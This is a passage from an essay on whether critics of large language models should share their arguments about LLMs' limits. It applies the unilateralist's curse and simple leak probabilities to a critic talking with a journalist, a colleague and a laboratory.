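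History gives a reason to doubt the remedies. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries. They answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists used to be so deferential that the curse pushed them towards a better balance. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on their concession. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that people often assume the curse affects everyone, but those who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously.

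The 65% figure also assumes that critics make mistakes independently. Critics who have read the same arguments will tend to make the same mistakes, which brings the figure closer to 10%.

The unilateralist's curse concerns the chance that at least one person speaks. It hardly matters any more for the verdict on LLMs, because LeCun, Sutton and Marcus have already spoken. It still matters for an alternative that is private, because one disclosure can make it public permanently. But a critic's silence protects such an idea less than she might think. If nine other people know it and each independently has a 10% chance of disclosing it, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them will, whatever she does.

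### A journalist, a colleague and a laboratory

Suppose a critic is 60% sure that LLMs will never produce dangerous AI. She has no alternative to offer and can explain only part of why they fail. One of her reasons is familiar, that an LLM's weights stay fixed after training. The other is an argument she has never seen in print. She searches the literature for it, because she has little to protect if it is already published. She finds nothing, and estimates a 5% chance that the argument would save a laboratory a month, by pointing it towards a successor or showing it how to repair LLMs. By that estimate, giving the laboratory her argument would bring dangerous AI forward by about a day and a half on average.

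A journalist asks the critic whether AI companies have bet on the wrong technology. She can answer, "Probably, but whatever replaces it could be more dangerous." Putting both points in one sentence makes it harder for the journalist to print the first without the second. She can also explain the problem of fixed weights, which laboratories already know about. She leaves out the unpublished argument, because few readers could judge it and every laboratory would see it.

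Next, a colleague who works on making LLMs safe asks whether to change subject. The critic gives the 60% along with her verdict, since the work on LLMs may still be needed. She also explains the unpublished argument and asks the colleague to look for mistakes in it. If there is a 5% chance that the colleague will let it slip to a laboratory, telling the colleague brings dangerous AI forward by less than two hours on average. Finding out whether the argument is any good is worth that risk. Telling 30 equally reliable colleagues would be unwise, because the chance that at least one of them leaks it would be 79%.

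Finally, a laboratory's research director invites her to explain what its models lack. She can repeat what she told the journalist. Before accepting a fee, she should say that she has another argument she won't share. She can also pass on Ruthenis's worry that removing a limitation may remove what makes the models safe. The director may reply that the laboratory found the same argument months ago and is already testing a repair. Then she has nothing left to keep from this laboratory, and she can help its staff look for ways the repair could go wrong.
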